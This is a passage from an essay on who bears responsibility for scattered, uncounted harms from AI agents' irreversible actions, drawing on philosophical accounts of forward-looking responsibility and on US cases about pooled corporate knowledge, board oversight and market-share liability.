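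Responsibility for future results is the kind that best fits cases where the total is unknown. Van de Poel and Sand adopt the philosopher Robert Goodin's account, in which responsible people satisfy themselves that some process will bring about the result, check now and then that it is still working, and change it if it isn't. Van de Poel and Sand add that the person must know of a feasible process and be able to keep it going in normal circumstances. The head of a bus company can be responsible for passengers' safety in this sense without being able to prevent a terrorist attack.

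By this standard, it would be unfair to make the kitchen retailer responsible for the total, because the retailer knows of no way to calculate it. A hosting platform does know of a way to calculate the total for its own customers. Nobody can currently do this for all AI systems.

Van de Poel and Sand think people can take on responsibility for something they don't yet control, if they can reasonably expect to gain control by trying. In their example, a woman who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood has no power over speed limits, but she can organise her neighbours or stand for the city council. Taking on responsibility in this way is usually admirable but optional. It may become a duty if the problem is serious and urgent, and the person has or could acquire rare abilities and already has some connection to the problem. Large developers clearly meet the last two conditions, because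 they built the models and few others could add a counter to millions of tool calls in an afternoon. Whether the problem is serious enough depends partly on the total number of risky actions, which nobody knows, but the intrusions of 2026 are probably enough evidence to justify finding out.

Being best placed to do something doesn't automatically make it a duty. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes the 2015 book for inferring one from the other, because the person best placed to achieve one good thing may have to give up something better to do it. A small hosting company with two security engineers might do more good by having them fix a known flaw than build a counting system. This objection is much weaker for the largest platforms, which have the resources to do both.

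In his later article, Thompson accepts that after a disaster there may be too little individual blame to match the harm. His remedy is to name particular people as overseers, who must monitor how an organisation is set up and change it or recommend changes. If it fails again, everyone will know whom to ask. He contrasts this with the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which complained that "information was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled". Neither phrase identifies who failed to act, so a reader who wanted to prevent the next failure couldn't tell whose job needed to change. "Nobody counted the deletions" has the same defect. Thompson admits that his solution adds more hands, although these would have precisely defined duties. A government has somebody with the authority to appoint overseers, but for a chain of private companies in several countries, the companies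 or their governments would first have to agree on who has that authority.

### What courts have done about scattered knowledge

American courts have dealt with each part of this problem, though always in a setting that is simpler than a chain of separate firms.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, and the bank had not filed the reports that federal law required. Each time, he handed over several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank argued that no employee had both known about the withdrawals and understood that they had to be reported. The trial judge told the jury to add together what the employees knew, so that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and another knew a second part, the bank knew both. The appeals court upheld the conviction, partly because it saw evidence that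 the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

Treating a company as knowing what its employees collectively know would defeat one version of the argument from ignorance. Suppose a developer's billing department knows that customers made 10 billion tool calls last month, and its researchers know that 0.8% of calls appear irreversible. The company could hardly claim not to know that there were about 80 million irreversible calls just because the two groups hadn't shared their figures. But in 2010 a federal appeals court refused to let the government prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims by adding up what separate employees knew.

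The rule that pools employees' knowledge depends on their having one employer. The bank could have trained its cashiers or sent their records to someone who checked them. A developer and 50,000 operators have no common employer to do this, so a court that pooled their knowledge would convict each of them on the basis of what strangers knew.

A second group of cases concerns boards of directors. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors, and shareholders sued its directors for not preventing the illegal payments. In 1996 a Delaware court said that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. Directors would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to do so, so shareholders rarely win these cases.

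Shareholders had more success in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings for years, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue. It reasoned that safety was so important to a company that sold only food that the board needed some way to monitor it.

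The ruling comes close to creating a duty to find out. The directors couldn't defend themselves by saying that nobody had told them, because they were supposed to have set up a way to be told. By analogy, the directors of a company that sells agents might need some system for learning what those agents do. But directors owe this duty to their own company, and it mainly covers lawbreaking and dangers to that company. An operator with an expected 0.002 losses a year has no important danger to monitor. All 50,000 boards could do everything Delaware law requires without any of them learning about the losses at other companies.

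Market-share liability is the only one of these doctrines designed for separate firms. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff had developed tumours that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. Around 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she couldn't find out which had made her mother's. The Supreme Court of California let her sue a group of manufacturers that together accounted for a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove it hadn't made the drug her mother took.

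The court thus made companies pay even though nobody could trace the harm to one of them, and their ignorance of where their own pills had gone didn't excuse them. This worked because one company's DES was the same as another's, whereas AI agents differ much more. A deletion by a careless agent with no backups is riskier than one by an agent whose operator keeps a copy for 14 days, so a company's share of the deletions could be very different from its share of the risk. *Pharmaceutical Pollution from Human Use and the Polluter Pays Principle* describes a similar difficulty with charging companies for traces of medicine in water. Manufacturers, doctors and patients all contribute, their contributions are hard to measure, and even perfect measurements wouldn't settle which contributions should count.

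Calculating a firm's share also requires knowing the total. Suppose agents' deletions cause £10 million of losses that nobody can trace, and one hosting platform admits that its customers' agents made 400 million deletions. The platform owes £4 million if agents made a billion deletions in total, because its share is 40%, but only £2 million if they made 2 billion. In *Sindell*, the court could hope to reconstruct the market from old sales figures, although even that proved difficult in practice. With agents, a platform that kept good records would have to pay based on a total that includes firms with no records. A court could make unfavourable assumptions about the firms that hadn't counted, provided it knew which firms they were.
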